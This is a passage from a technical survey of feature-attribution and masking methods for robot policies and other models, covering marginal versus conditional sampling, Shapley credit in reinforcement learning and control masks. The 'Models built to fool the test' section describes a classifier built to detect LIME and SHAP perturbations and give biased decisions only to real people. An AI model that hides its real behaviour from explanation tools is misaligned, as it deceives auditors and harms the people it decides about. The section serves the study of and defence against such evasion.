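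Marginal sampling guarantees that each value occurred in a recording, but not that the values occurred together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which a model has three inputs and the third is always the product of the other two. If a researcher keeps $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$ and draws the third from the recordings, it will almost never be 6. The model then receives an input that breaks a rule that always held in its training data. Robot data follows many rules like this. For example, the joint angles determine where the arm appears in the camera image.

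Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, direct this argument at permutation importance, which is the rise in a model's error after someone shuffles one feature's values across the data. Shuffling is marginal sampling on the whole dataset at once. For a linear model fitted by least squares they derive the expected importance of feature $j$ as

$$2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2,$$

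where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient, $x_{ij}$ the feature's value in example $i$ and $\bar x_j$ its mean. Only the coefficient and the feature's own spread appear. Correlations with other features drop out of the formula, although they do affect how precisely the data determine the coefficient. Shuffling creates impossible combinations here too, but they do little harm, because a linear model's outputs far from the data follow from the slopes it learned on the data.

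A flexible network has no such constraint. Take two normally distributed features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and a task where the correct action is simply $x_1$. Consider the policies

$$u=x_1+c\,\max(0,\ |x_1-x_2|-1)$$

with $c=0$ and with $c=5$. In the recordings the features differ by more than 1 in only 0.16% of cases, so the two policies agree on the other 99.8% and the extra term adds almost nothing to the training error. After marginal sampling the features differ by more than 1 in 48% of cases. The average squared effect of masking $x_2$ is exactly 0 for one policy and about 14 for the other, even though the variance of the correct action is only 1. Nearly all of the 14 comes from inputs that training hardly ever produced.

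Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, calling methods based on unrestricted shuffling flawed because of extrapolation errors. They propose three alternatives and report that these reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

Kumar and colleagues go too far when they call it "inherently misleading" to change some features of an example before running the model. If two features are independent, marginal sampling creates no impossible combinations. It also gives the right answer for the policy with $c=5$ when used to test functional dependence. The error is to report the 14 as a measure of what the policy does with $x_2$ on its usual inputs. Kumar and colleagues also describe the choice of method as a catch-22, because conditional sampling avoids impossible combinations but needs a model of how the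 features are related.

### Models built to fool the test

The extrapolation argument shows that a model's behaviour on masked inputs can differ from its behaviour on real ones. Slack and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, deliberately built classifiers that behave differently on the two. LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining a single prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the classifier's outputs on them. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and one common version fills in missing features by marginal sampling.

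The attack needs a biased classifier $f$, which might decide entirely by race, and a harmless one $\psi$, which uses a feature unrelated to race. The attacker produces altered copies of real data in the same way as the explanation method and trains a detector to tell the copies from the originals. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes the detector as a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote. The finished classifier is

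$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector classes } x \text{ as real,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

People get the biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly get the harmless ones and so produce harmless explanations. *SHLIME* (2025) plots records from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, alongside LIME's altered copies, and concludes from the plot that a classifier can feasibly separate the two, as the detector must.

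Ordinary training doesn't reward a policy for detecting masks, so a Pong agent is unlikely to contain such a switch. The construction matters as a worst case because it shows that if a model can recognise altered inputs, its responses to them may not resemble its behaviour on real ones. Increasing $K$ makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) presents a defence against the attack based on anomaly detection, and reports that SHAP is easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's altered inputs are more realistic. This is a reason to prefer recorded values to invented ones, although recorded values can still be combined in impossible ways.

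### Five ways of removing a word

Hase and colleagues compared replacements directly, using language models. They trained ten seeds each of BERT and the related model RoBERTa on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the SNLI dataset) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). Then they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways and measured accuracy. Each method removed the same words, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to the replacement.

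| Method | What happens to a removed word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The rest of the network can't draw on it | One of the two best |
| Placeholder | A special mask symbol takes its place | One of the two best |
| Deletion | The sentence closes up around the gap | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace the numbers that represent it | Up to 10.5 points below the placeholder (BERT, SST-2) |
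| Likely words | A language model proposes words, and the researchers average over them | Often more than 10 points below the best |

On SNLI, the best method beat the third-best by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, it did so by up to 2.4 points for BERT and 4.7 for RoBERTa. Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the placeholder for models with no special training. When they trained BERT on SNLI with masked text included, accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points and the differences between replacements almost vanished.

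Surprisingly, the likely words lowered accuracy the most, even though they should produce the most natural text. Hase and colleagues use accuracy to estimate how closely the masked input resembles the model's training data, but that estimate is probably unreliable here. If a language model replaces "terrible" in a review with "wonderful", the sentence still reads naturally but its sentiment changes. A classifier that correctly labels the new sentence is then marked wrong against the original label.

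BERT and RoBERTa first learned language by filling in placeholders, so a placeholder is a less unusual input for them than their later training data would suggest. A robot policy doesn't have this advantage unless its designers also trained it with a placeholder.

### The Interventional Significance Score

The Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies masking to robot policies that turn images and instructions into actions. The algorithm first computes the policy's action on the intact image. It then makes 100 random masks on a 7-by-7 grid, enlarges them to the size of the image, and blurs whatever each mask covers. For mask $k$ it records the squared change in the action, $\delta_k$. The score of location $i$ is

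$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{k,i})\,\delta_k,$$

where $N$ is the number of masks, $m_{k,i}$ is 1 if the location stayed sharp and 0 if it was blurred, and $p=0.3$ is the probability of staying sharp. This estimates the average change in the action when location $i$ is blurred along with a random selection of the others. With these settings a location is blurred in about 70 masks, give or take 4.6, and the divisor is always 70. Chance alone therefore moves the score by about 6.5%, even for a location that the policy ignores.

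A second measure, the nuisance mass ratio, is the share of the highest-scoring locations that lie on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones, with five random seeds and 25 attempts per task and seed. The policy tended to do worse on tasks with a higher ratio, and the correlation between the ratio and success was −0.77.

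The correlation is strong, but it is the best of five results, each using a different cutoff for what counts as high-scoring. The 205 data points are also far from independent. The seeds seem to have varied the test scenes and not the training, and many tasks have the same success rate under all five seeds. Success averaged 59% on the training tasks and 24% on the new ones, so unfamiliarity might cause both the failures and the scattered scores. The ratio also doesn't adjust for how much of the image is irrelevant. A random heatmap would score worse on tasks with small objects and a lot of background, and those tasks may be harder anyway.

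Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the squared change in action is a poor measure when several different actions would be reasonable, that the ratio needs accurate outlines of the irrelevant regions, and that they tested only one family of models.

They also claim that their replacement mitigates off-distribution artefacts, but they base this on a definition that their algorithm doesn't follow. The definition replaces one token at a time (a vector that represents an image patch or a piece of text) with the average token from the training data. They say this keeps the input within a "valid semantic subspace". That would be doubtful even if the algorithm followed the definition, because an average can lie far from all the vectors it averages. For example, the average of 100 mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.1.

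The algorithm blurs pixels instead of inserting average tokens, so the published scores lack any protection those tokens might offer. The blur covers about 70% of the image if $p$ is the probability of staying sharp, or 30% if $p$ is the masking ratio, as the paper calls it elsewhere. The image encoder then mixes information between patches, so the tokens for sharp patches change too.

The choice of settings doesn't support the claim either. Zhang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of $N$ and $p$ and kept the one that changed the action least. A small change could mean that the masks cause few artefacts or, equally, that they hide little, and this criterion would favour a mask that hid nothing. The results are also odd, because at $p=0.5$ the reported error was 50% higher with 200 masks than with 100, although the expected change per mask shouldn't depend on how many masks the researcher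 averages over.

Another test measures how closely changes in the ISS heatmap correlate with changes in the action when the researchers disturb irrelevant regions. The correlations were 0.78 for altered texture, 0.64 for warping and 0.72 for blurred patches, all higher than for heatmaps based on the network's attention. But ISS computes its heatmap from changes in the action, and the patch test uses the same kind of blurred patches, so some of the correlation comes from how the heatmap and the test are constructed.

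### Three masking styles on the same robots

Shi and colleagues use several replacements and explain what each one removes. Background colour hides an object's appearance and weakens its outline. Black removes texture and colour but can leave a silhouette. Pixelation removes fine detail but keeps the rough shape and position. The table gives the drop in success in percentage points, averaged over four sets of simulated tasks. OpenVLA is another policy of the same general type as $\pi_{0.5}$.

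| Policy and masked region | Background colour | Black | Pixelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, target object | 76.5 | 45.9 | 29.2 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, gripper | 52.9 | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| OpenVLA, gripper | 52.3 | 8.7 | 34.5 |
| OpenVLA, whole robot | 69.4 | 66.0 | 66.9 |

The silhouette may explain why a black gripper does so little harm, since the policy can still locate the gripper. On one set of tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 97% of the time with a black gripper and 3% with the gripper painted out. But location can't be the only factor, because OpenVLA succeeded 72% of the time on the same tasks with a black gripper and under 4% with a pixelated one, although pixelation also preserves the gripper's rough position. The blocky pattern may have disrupted the policy, or OpenVLA may need some detail of the clean silhouette that pixelation destroys.

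Shi and colleagues describe their main results as averages over masking styles, but the separate figures are more informative. $\pi_{0.5}$ loses an average of 24 points when the gripper is masked, yet none of the three styles gives a result close to that. OpenVLA loses 66 to 69 points however the researchers hide the robot, so that result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one style. The evidence about the background is weaker. $\pi_{0.5}$ loses 25 points and OpenVLA 30 when the background is blacked out, but only 8 and 3 when it is pixelated. Pixelation leaves the room's layout visible, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the policies use that layout.

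### Images that contradict the instruction

Lin and colleagues replaced the whole image to test whether a policy follows its instructions. They trained the policy on short movements, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left, then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's joint readings fixed. They used 100 cases for each condition. The last column gives the average cosine between the predicted and demonstrated movements, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one.

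| Image | Share of movements in the instructed direction | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded with this instruction | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| None | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Another from the same scene | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Removing the image tests the policy on a kind of input it never trained on. Substituting another image from the same scene is close to marginal sampling, with the whole image treated as one block. The substitute is a real image, but it doesn't match the instruction or the joint readings, so a lower score could reflect either lost information or that mismatch.

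The contradictory image gives better evidence because reliance on the image and confusion at its strangeness would produce different results. If the strangeness only made the policy erratic, about half the movements should still go the right way. Even a policy that always moved the same way when confused would score about 0.5, because the instructions came in opposite pairs. The policy scored 0.35, three standard errors lower, so the content of the image was affecting how the arm moved.

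As Lin and colleagues say, this is their strongest evidence that the policy depends on the image, but the dependence looks partial. A policy that followed the image alone should score about 0.02, with an average cosine near −0.95. The observed cosine was 0.03, so on average the movements went neither with the instruction nor against it. The instruction may still have had some influence, or its conflict with the image may have made the movements erratic. The result is also harder to interpret because the joint readings still came from the original moment and may have contradicted the arm's position in the new image.

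## Sample replacements that fit the rest of the observation

If a robot's joint readings come from one moment and its camera image from another, the policy receives an observation that contradicts itself. Conditional sampling avoids this by taking replacement values only from observations that match the current one on every unmasked feature. Let $S$ be the set of unmasked features, $o_S$ their current values and $O$ a random draw from the visited distribution. The policy's output under the mask is then

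$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a\mid O)\ \big|\ O_S=o_S\big],$$

which is the average probability of action $a$ over the visited observations that share those values. All of them are observations the policy really meets, so its behaviour on strange inputs can't affect the result.

Replacing a feature with sampled values that fit the rest of the observation has almost no effect when another feature carries the same information. A researcher therefore has to mask several combinations of features and divide the effect among the individual features.

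### Finding values that fit

With few features, a researcher can search the recordings for exact matches. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) did this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* for a random forest that predicted whether someone had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. Ten yes-or-no features have only 1,024 combinations, so matches are easy to find. Matches are much harder to find for sensor readings with several decimal places, because those readings hardly ever repeat.

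Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, adapted a popular explanation method to related features. One of their procedures, as Janzing and colleagues restate it, accepts near matches and gives recorded observation $o^i$ the weight

$$w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad d_i^2=\frac{1}{|S|}\,(o_S-o_S^i)^\top\,\Sigma_S^{-1}\,(o_S-o_S^i).$$

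Here $|S|$ is the number of unmasked features and $\Sigma_S$ is their covariance matrix, which makes differences count less in directions where the features vary a lot. The researcher copies the masked features from each record into the current observation, runs the model, and takes the weighted average of the outputs. With the software's default of $\sigma^2=0.1$, a record at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.29 and one at distance 1 has a weight of 0.007.

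Weighting records by their distance from the observation works poorly when there are many features. For 1,000 normally distributed features, the squared distance from a typical observation to the records is about 2, give or take 0.08. No record is close, and most have weights within a factor of about two of each other, so the weighted average is nearly the same as marginal sampling.

Another option is a generative model, which learns to produce plausible observations. Frye and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an observation into a few numbers and a second turns such numbers back into an observation. They added a third network that predicts a distribution over the compressed numbers from the unmasked features alone. To generate a replacement, they sampled numbers from this distribution and passed them through the second network. The generative model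 may still produce impossible observations, and feeding these to the policy can bring back masking artefacts.

It is also possible to skip the replacement values and train a new network, $g$, to predict the original model's output from part of the input. It learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\pi(a\mid O)-g(O_S)\big|^2$$

over many observations and many choices of $S$. Different observations often look identical once some features are hidden, so the best possible prediction is the average of their outputs, which is $v(S)$. Take the version of the braking example in which the sensor and the light disagree 5% of the time. For the policy that reads only the sensor, a network that sees the light on and the sensor hidden should learn to output 0.95. Frye and colleagues marked hidden features with −1, a value that never occurred in the data. This placeholder is harmless because $g$ trains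 on it and the original model never receives it.

They compared the approaches by how well each predicted the model's full output from partial input. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Data | Marginal sampling | Generative model | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Age of abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
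| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

None of these errors can reach zero, because partial input doesn't determine the output. On the drug data, exact matching gives the best achievable error, 0.0436. Subtracting this from each method's error leaves 0.0198 for marginal sampling, 0.0100 for the generative model and 0.0005 for the trained predictor. These correspond to typical errors in the estimated probability of about 0.14, 0.10 and 0.02. The generative model removed only about half of marginal sampling's excess squared error, while the trained predictor removed nearly all of it. The predictor also needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model as the generative approach did.

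The same generative model can be used for many models trained on the same data, whereas the predictor has to be retrained for each. This advantage matters less for policies, because each policy visits its own distribution of states and would need its own generative model.

### Dividing the credit between the sensor and the light

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* illustrates it with a parliament of 100 in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit. For features, the "winnings" are the policy's output, and the Shapley value of feature $i$ among $n$ features is

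$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in random order. The formula gives the average change in $v$ at the moment when feature $i$ is revealed. With only $A$ and $B$, there are two orders, and

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(\{A\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{A,B\})-v(\{B\})\big].$$

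Now take the four braking policies at $(1,1)$, in the original version where the sensor and the light always agree. With conditional sampling, every policy brakes with probability 0.5 when both features are hidden and with probability 1 when either is known, because each reveals the other. The credit for $A$ is therefore $\frac12(1-0.5)+\frac12(1-1)=0.25$, and $B$ gets the same. Marginal sampling separates some of the policies:

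| Policy brakes if | Neither known | $A$ known | $B$ known | Both known | Marginal credit for $A$, $B$ | Conditional credit for $A$, $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $B$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $A$ or $B$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The four middle columns give the braking probabilities under marginal sampling. These probabilities differ for all four policies, but the credits are the same for "and" and "or", so a researcher should keep both the probabilities and the credits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that the two kinds of sampling give the same credits only when features are independent. That is correct as a general rule for functions, but at this observation the credits for "and" and "or" are the same under both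 kinds of sampling even though the features are dependent.

When both features are hidden, the table's marginal sampling follows Janzing and colleagues' definition and copies them together from one recorded observation, which keeps the relation between them. Drawing them separately would give each feature a credit of 0.375 for "and" and 0.125 for "or". These credits would distinguish "and" from "or", but only because the samples would include impossible inputs even when every feature is hidden.

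Shapley's rule is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the credits must add up to the difference in $v$ between knowing every feature and knowing none, here 0.5, and a feature that never changes $v$ must get zero. The second condition can mislead because it concerns $v$, not the policy. With conditional sampling, a light that the policy ignores can still change $v$ and therefore get credit.

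A few observations in which the sensor and light disagree barely reduce the credit that conditional sampling gives the ignored light. If the two differ in 5% of observations and the policy reads only the sensor, the sensor gets 0.275 and the light gets 0.225, or 45% of the total.

Conditional credit also depends on how many features the researcher lists. If ten features always have the same value and the policy reads one of them, each gets 0.05 of credit. Chen and colleagues found this kind of dilution in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features they were explaining, conditional sampling gave it credit and the other features got less, although the model had not changed.

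### What the two sides are measuring

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling with linear models, where they take a feature's correct credit to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean, $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$. In one experiment, they picked four of the 561 features in a smartphone motion dataset at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Marginal sampling came closer than conditional sampling to the credits they took as correct. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is exactly that formula, so the experiment measures how far conditional sampling departs from the marginal answer and can't show which answer is better.

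Aas and colleagues write that assuming independent features can give "very wrong explanations" even for a linear model. The two papers appear to contradict each other because they have different targets. Aas and colleagues treat the conditional Shapley values as the true ones, so they consider marginal sampling a poor approximation.

Frye and colleagues offer evidence that doesn't depend so directly on the definition. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned over \$50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the person's recorded sex changed. The new network agreed with the old one on over 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Marginal sampling now gave sex a credit of zero, while conditional sampling gave similar credits for the two networks. The new network presumably infers much of the same information from other features.

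This is a serious problem for someone checking whether a model treats men and women alike, because the zero from marginal sampling seems to show that it does. It is less of a problem for someone asking what the network computes. If a clerk enters the wrong sex, the old network may change its prediction and the new one won't, and marginal sampling correctly detects that difference. For a policy, the equivalent error is a faulty sensor reading.

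In their other main experiment, they generated data for which the correct answer was known: 10,000 examples with 20 features each. In 99% of the examples, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to pick out these outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give the first five features the most credit. Marginal sampling failed this test in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds with the most noise, while conditional sampling failed far less often. Marginal sampling failed because it mixes features from an example whose hidden value is 0 with features from one whose value is 1, which creates a new outlier that the detector responds to.

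An outlier detector responds to unusual combinations of feature values, so it is about the worst case for marginal sampling. Some policies may resemble it, such as a robot policy that stops the arm when the camera and joint readings disagree. Marginal sampling would repeatedly trigger the stop and assign a lot of credit to features that play no part in ordinary movement.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional sampling depends on the purpose, and they tested each on a task that suits it. For loans, they ranked each applicant's features by credit and set them to their average values one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This had to happen, because in their linear model a feature's marginal credit equals the change in log odds from setting it to its mean. For genes, they simulated a drug response that depended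 on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had not picked.

Frye and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the gene result. If a model predicts as well as its data allow, conditional sampling gives the true probability of the outcome given the known features $S$. The credits then describe the data and don't depend on how the model works. On the drug data, they trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated credits from the forests' accuracy. These agreed with the original forest's conditional credits.

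Neither side has shown the other to be wrong, and researchers can use the two kinds of credit together. If marginal credit for the light is 0.5 and conditional credit is 0.25, then the policy reads the light, and the sensor could have supplied the same information.

### Keeping only plausible combinations

A compromise is to draw replacements from the feature's marginal distribution but discard those that produce an implausible observation. This tests the policy only on inputs it might encounter, and assigns no importance to a feature the policy ignores, as long as enough varied replacements remain.

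The result depends on the probability limit below which the researcher discards observations. With 5% disagreements, the observations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have probability 0.025. A limit of 0.02 keeps both, and the policy that reads only the sensor gets credits of 0.5 and 0, as with ordinary marginal sampling. A limit of 0.03 leaves only the agreeing cases, and the credits become 0.25 and 0.25. Because a small change in an arbitrary limit can switch the result from one side of the dispute to the other, researchers should report results for several limits.

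The compromise also needs a model of which observations are plausible, and when there are many features, that model can be as hard to build as the one for conditional sampling.

### Credit for an action, a return or a forecast

Which feature values occur together depends on which states the policy visits. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that earlier researchers had usually applied the SHAP software directly to policies, which implicitly treats the features as independent. Their own method instead uses a conditional distribution based on how often the policy visits each state.

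This can change the credit even when the action in a state stays the same. In one of the small grid worlds, an optimal agent can choose its direction from a particular square using the horizontal coordinate alone, because it never enters the other square where that coordinate would be ambiguous. The credit would have to be divided differently for a less skilled agent that sometimes entered the other square.

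Their framework, which they extended in 2025, separately measures how much a feature contributes to the action, to the return the agent achieves, and to a prediction of that return. For the action, $v(S)$ is the conditional average defined above. For the return, the agent follows that average policy in the state in question and its normal policy everywhere else. For the prediction, the agent's behaviour stays fixed and only the prediction is made with less information.

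*A Theoretical Framework* illustrates the difference with a vehicle that passes two road signs. The first shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrows. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the destination.

At the first sign, either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the junction. The probability of turning right is 1 if either is known and 0.5 if neither is, so each gets a credit of 0.25 for the action. Both get zero for the return, because turning left leads to an equally short route and the vehicle scores 8 either way. At the second sign, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The vehicle scores 9 with either clue and an average of 4 with neither, so the arrow and the distance each get a credit of 2.5 for the return.

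The framework therefore gives half the credit to a distance that the vehicle never uses. Marginal sampling would give 0.5 to the arrow for the first turn and nothing to the distance. The paper defends its choice by arguing that trained networks usually respond to all their inputs to some degree, so truly ignored features are rare. This argument is weak, because the distance would get a marginal credit close to zero if the network barely responded to it, and that is useful to know. The paper also argues that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning, which is the same objection to marginal sampling that Frye and colleagues raise.

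Predictions need their own category because a feature can help forecast the return without affecting what the agent does. In another grid world, going north is always best and the returns from the four squares are 8, 8, 9 and 9. The forecast is 8.5 when the agent's position is unknown and falls to 8 when we learn that the agent is in the lower row, so the vertical coordinate gets a credit of −0.5. Its credit for both the action and the achieved return is zero, because the agent would go north anyway. Applying Shapley values to an agent's value function, which is its own forecast of the return, explains the forecast, but researchers may wrongly present the result as an explanation of behaviour.

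A feature can also receive negative credit for the return. In a taxi game, Beechey and colleagues examined a moment before the taxi had picked up its passenger. Giving the policy the destination lowered the expected return, because when the passenger's location was missing, the taxi became more likely to drive straight to the destination.

This result describes an average policy that exists only in the calculation. *A Theoretical Framework* proves that this average policy is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies that use only the known features. But the trained network itself might behave differently if the passenger's location were actually missing.

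### Estimating the credits for larger problems

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every subset of features and every state, and 24 features have 16.8 million subsets. Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL replaces this calculation with two trained networks. One predicts the policy's output from partial observations, much like Frye and colleagues' trained predictor. The other learns to output the Shapley values directly, so explaining a new state takes a single run.

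They checked accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states. Each network's mean squared error, averaged over 20 runs, fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 means a probability is typically off by 0.1, which would be large relative to credits of around 0.25, though the actual errors were smaller. Errors in the first network also carried over into the second.

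In larger versions of the game, the amount of training hardly grew with the size of the problem:

| Features | States, at least | Updates for the partial-observation network | Updates for the Shapley network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

These figures show that training stabilizes, but nobody can compute the correct credits at this scale. As Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge, a low error in the second network means only that it has learned to explain the first network's estimates, which may be wrong.

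They also tried doing without the first network. At each training step, they drew one state that matched the known features and used the policy's output for that state. A single draw is noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy they got with exact values. The method requires drawing a matching state, which is easy with 53 states but is the original difficulty with camera images.

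Old recordings cause a further problem, because an agent that is still learning visits different states from the finished one. Reweighting the old data to resemble data from the final policy reduced the error, but fresh data from that policy still gave better results. When the agent and the explanation networks trained together, the error rose sharply as the agent improved, unless the explanation networks received at least ten updates per agent update.

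Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) apply Shapley values to agents that play Atari games from images in *ReShap*. A network first compresses each screen into 16 numbers, which serve as the features. They then record the agent's states and actions over 1,000 episodes, compute the Shapley values, and fit simple models that imitate the agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, a decision tree scored almost exactly as well as the agents trained with the algorithms PPO and DQN. In RoadRunner, its scores were 102.7% and 98.9% of theirs, respectively. A linear formula did badly, and its score in RoadRunner fell to about zero.

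None of this tests the credits, because the simple models learn from the recorded actions and don't use the Shapley values. *ReShap* defines the credits by conditional sampling, but its algorithm calls SHAP without specifying how to draw the missing features. Since the 16 numbers have no stated meaning, a high credit for one of them doesn't identify anything on the screen.

In both Atari games, the agents trained with a third algorithm, A2C, took the same action at every step, and their features received negligible credit. That is correct, but any method that compares outputs would pass this check, because a constant policy gives the same output for every replacement value. The LunarLander results are easier to interpret because that game's features are physical quantities. Vertical speed had the highest credit for all three agents, which is plausible because the craft has to land softly.

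LunarLander also shows that judging an explanation by its agreement with the agent on visited states can mislead. For the DQN agent, the decision tree chose the agent's action in 78% of states and another simple model, logistic regression, did so in 73%. Yet the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's return and logistic regression earned 198.4%. A few disagreements in critical states can affect return more than many disagreements elsewhere. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure.

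### Resampling steps of written reasoning

The same choice between artificial and fitting replacements arises with language models that reason in text before answering. To test whether one sentence of the reasoning matters, a researcher can delete or rewrite it by hand and let the model continue. But the continuation may partly reflect how the model handles text it might never have written itself. The researcher can instead have the model continue many times from the point just before the sentence.

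This is conditional sampling without the estimation problem, because a language model already defines a probability for every possible next sentence given the text so far and can supply fitting replacements itself. However, the method generates new text after the replaced sentence instead of holding the later text fixed, so the result measures the sentence's effect on all the reasoning that follows, as in a rollout.

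*Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting such reasoning requires resampling. Senthooran Rajamanoharan proposed one of its methods, which resamples repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is. Repetition is useful because an idea removed from one sentence can reappear in the next.

Replacing a sentence can understate the effect of its idea if the idea returns later. Suppose a model writes "I should check the date" in 90 of 100 resamples and expresses the same idea slightly later in 8 of the other 10. If it answers correctly 80% of the time with the idea and 30% without it, the 10 resamples without the sentence will be correct about 70% of the time, since $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.3=0.70$. The sentence therefore appears to raise accuracy by only 10 percentage points, although the idea raises it by 50. A researcher can correct this by resampling each time the idea returns until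 a continuation omits it. The number of rounds indicates how resilient the idea is.

Only 2 of the original 100 continuations lacked the idea completely. Removing a resilient idea therefore leads to reasoning that the model rarely produces, even though it wrote every word. The replacement sentences also add new content. If the model writes "the date doesn't matter" instead, accuracy could drop because the original idea is gone or because the new one is bad, and the researcher has to read the replacements to find out which.

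## Run control masks and measure the distortion

With any replacement, part of the change in the policy's action may come from the mask itself. To measure that part, a researcher can run a control mask that matches the test mask in size and kind of replacement but covers something known or believed to be irrelevant. If the control changes the action as often as the test mask does, the experiment gives no evidence that the policy uses the feature. This check requires only the trained policy and recordings of its behaviour.

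*See like a Robot* has a good example of control masks, using a policy that receives camera images plus a map of the 3D coordinates of the surface at each pixel. On eight simulated pick-and-place tasks, removing the coordinates of the robot and the target object, with the images left intact, cut success from 52.9% to 42.1%. Moving the same mask to a random irrelevant place gave 51.5%, and removing the same number of scattered pixels gave 52.5%. Success was thus 9.4 points lower with the original mask than with the moved one. If the researchers ran 50 episodes per task, as they did for each seed in their main experiments, the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

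The replacement was apparently a token that the policy had learned in training for pixels with no depth reading or with a surface more than 10 metres away. This may be why the controls did so little harm. But the token would rarely, if ever, have covered the robot's own arm in training, so the test mask may have been further from the training data than a control mask of the same size.

### What a control has to match

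Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide the effect of a mask into the lost content, the new colour and the shape of the mask. The shape can reveal what it covers, because a black patch cut to the outline of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To test for this, they cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner of the image, which keeps the area and colour but destroys the outline. The mask's colour can also mislead a classifier, and theirs often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse when the mask was black.

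The arrangement of the masked pieces also matters. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with black masks, averaged from nothing masked to everything masked. "Salient" pieces are those that score highly on an importance map.

| Masked pieces | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments that follow outlines in the image | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Small squares | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

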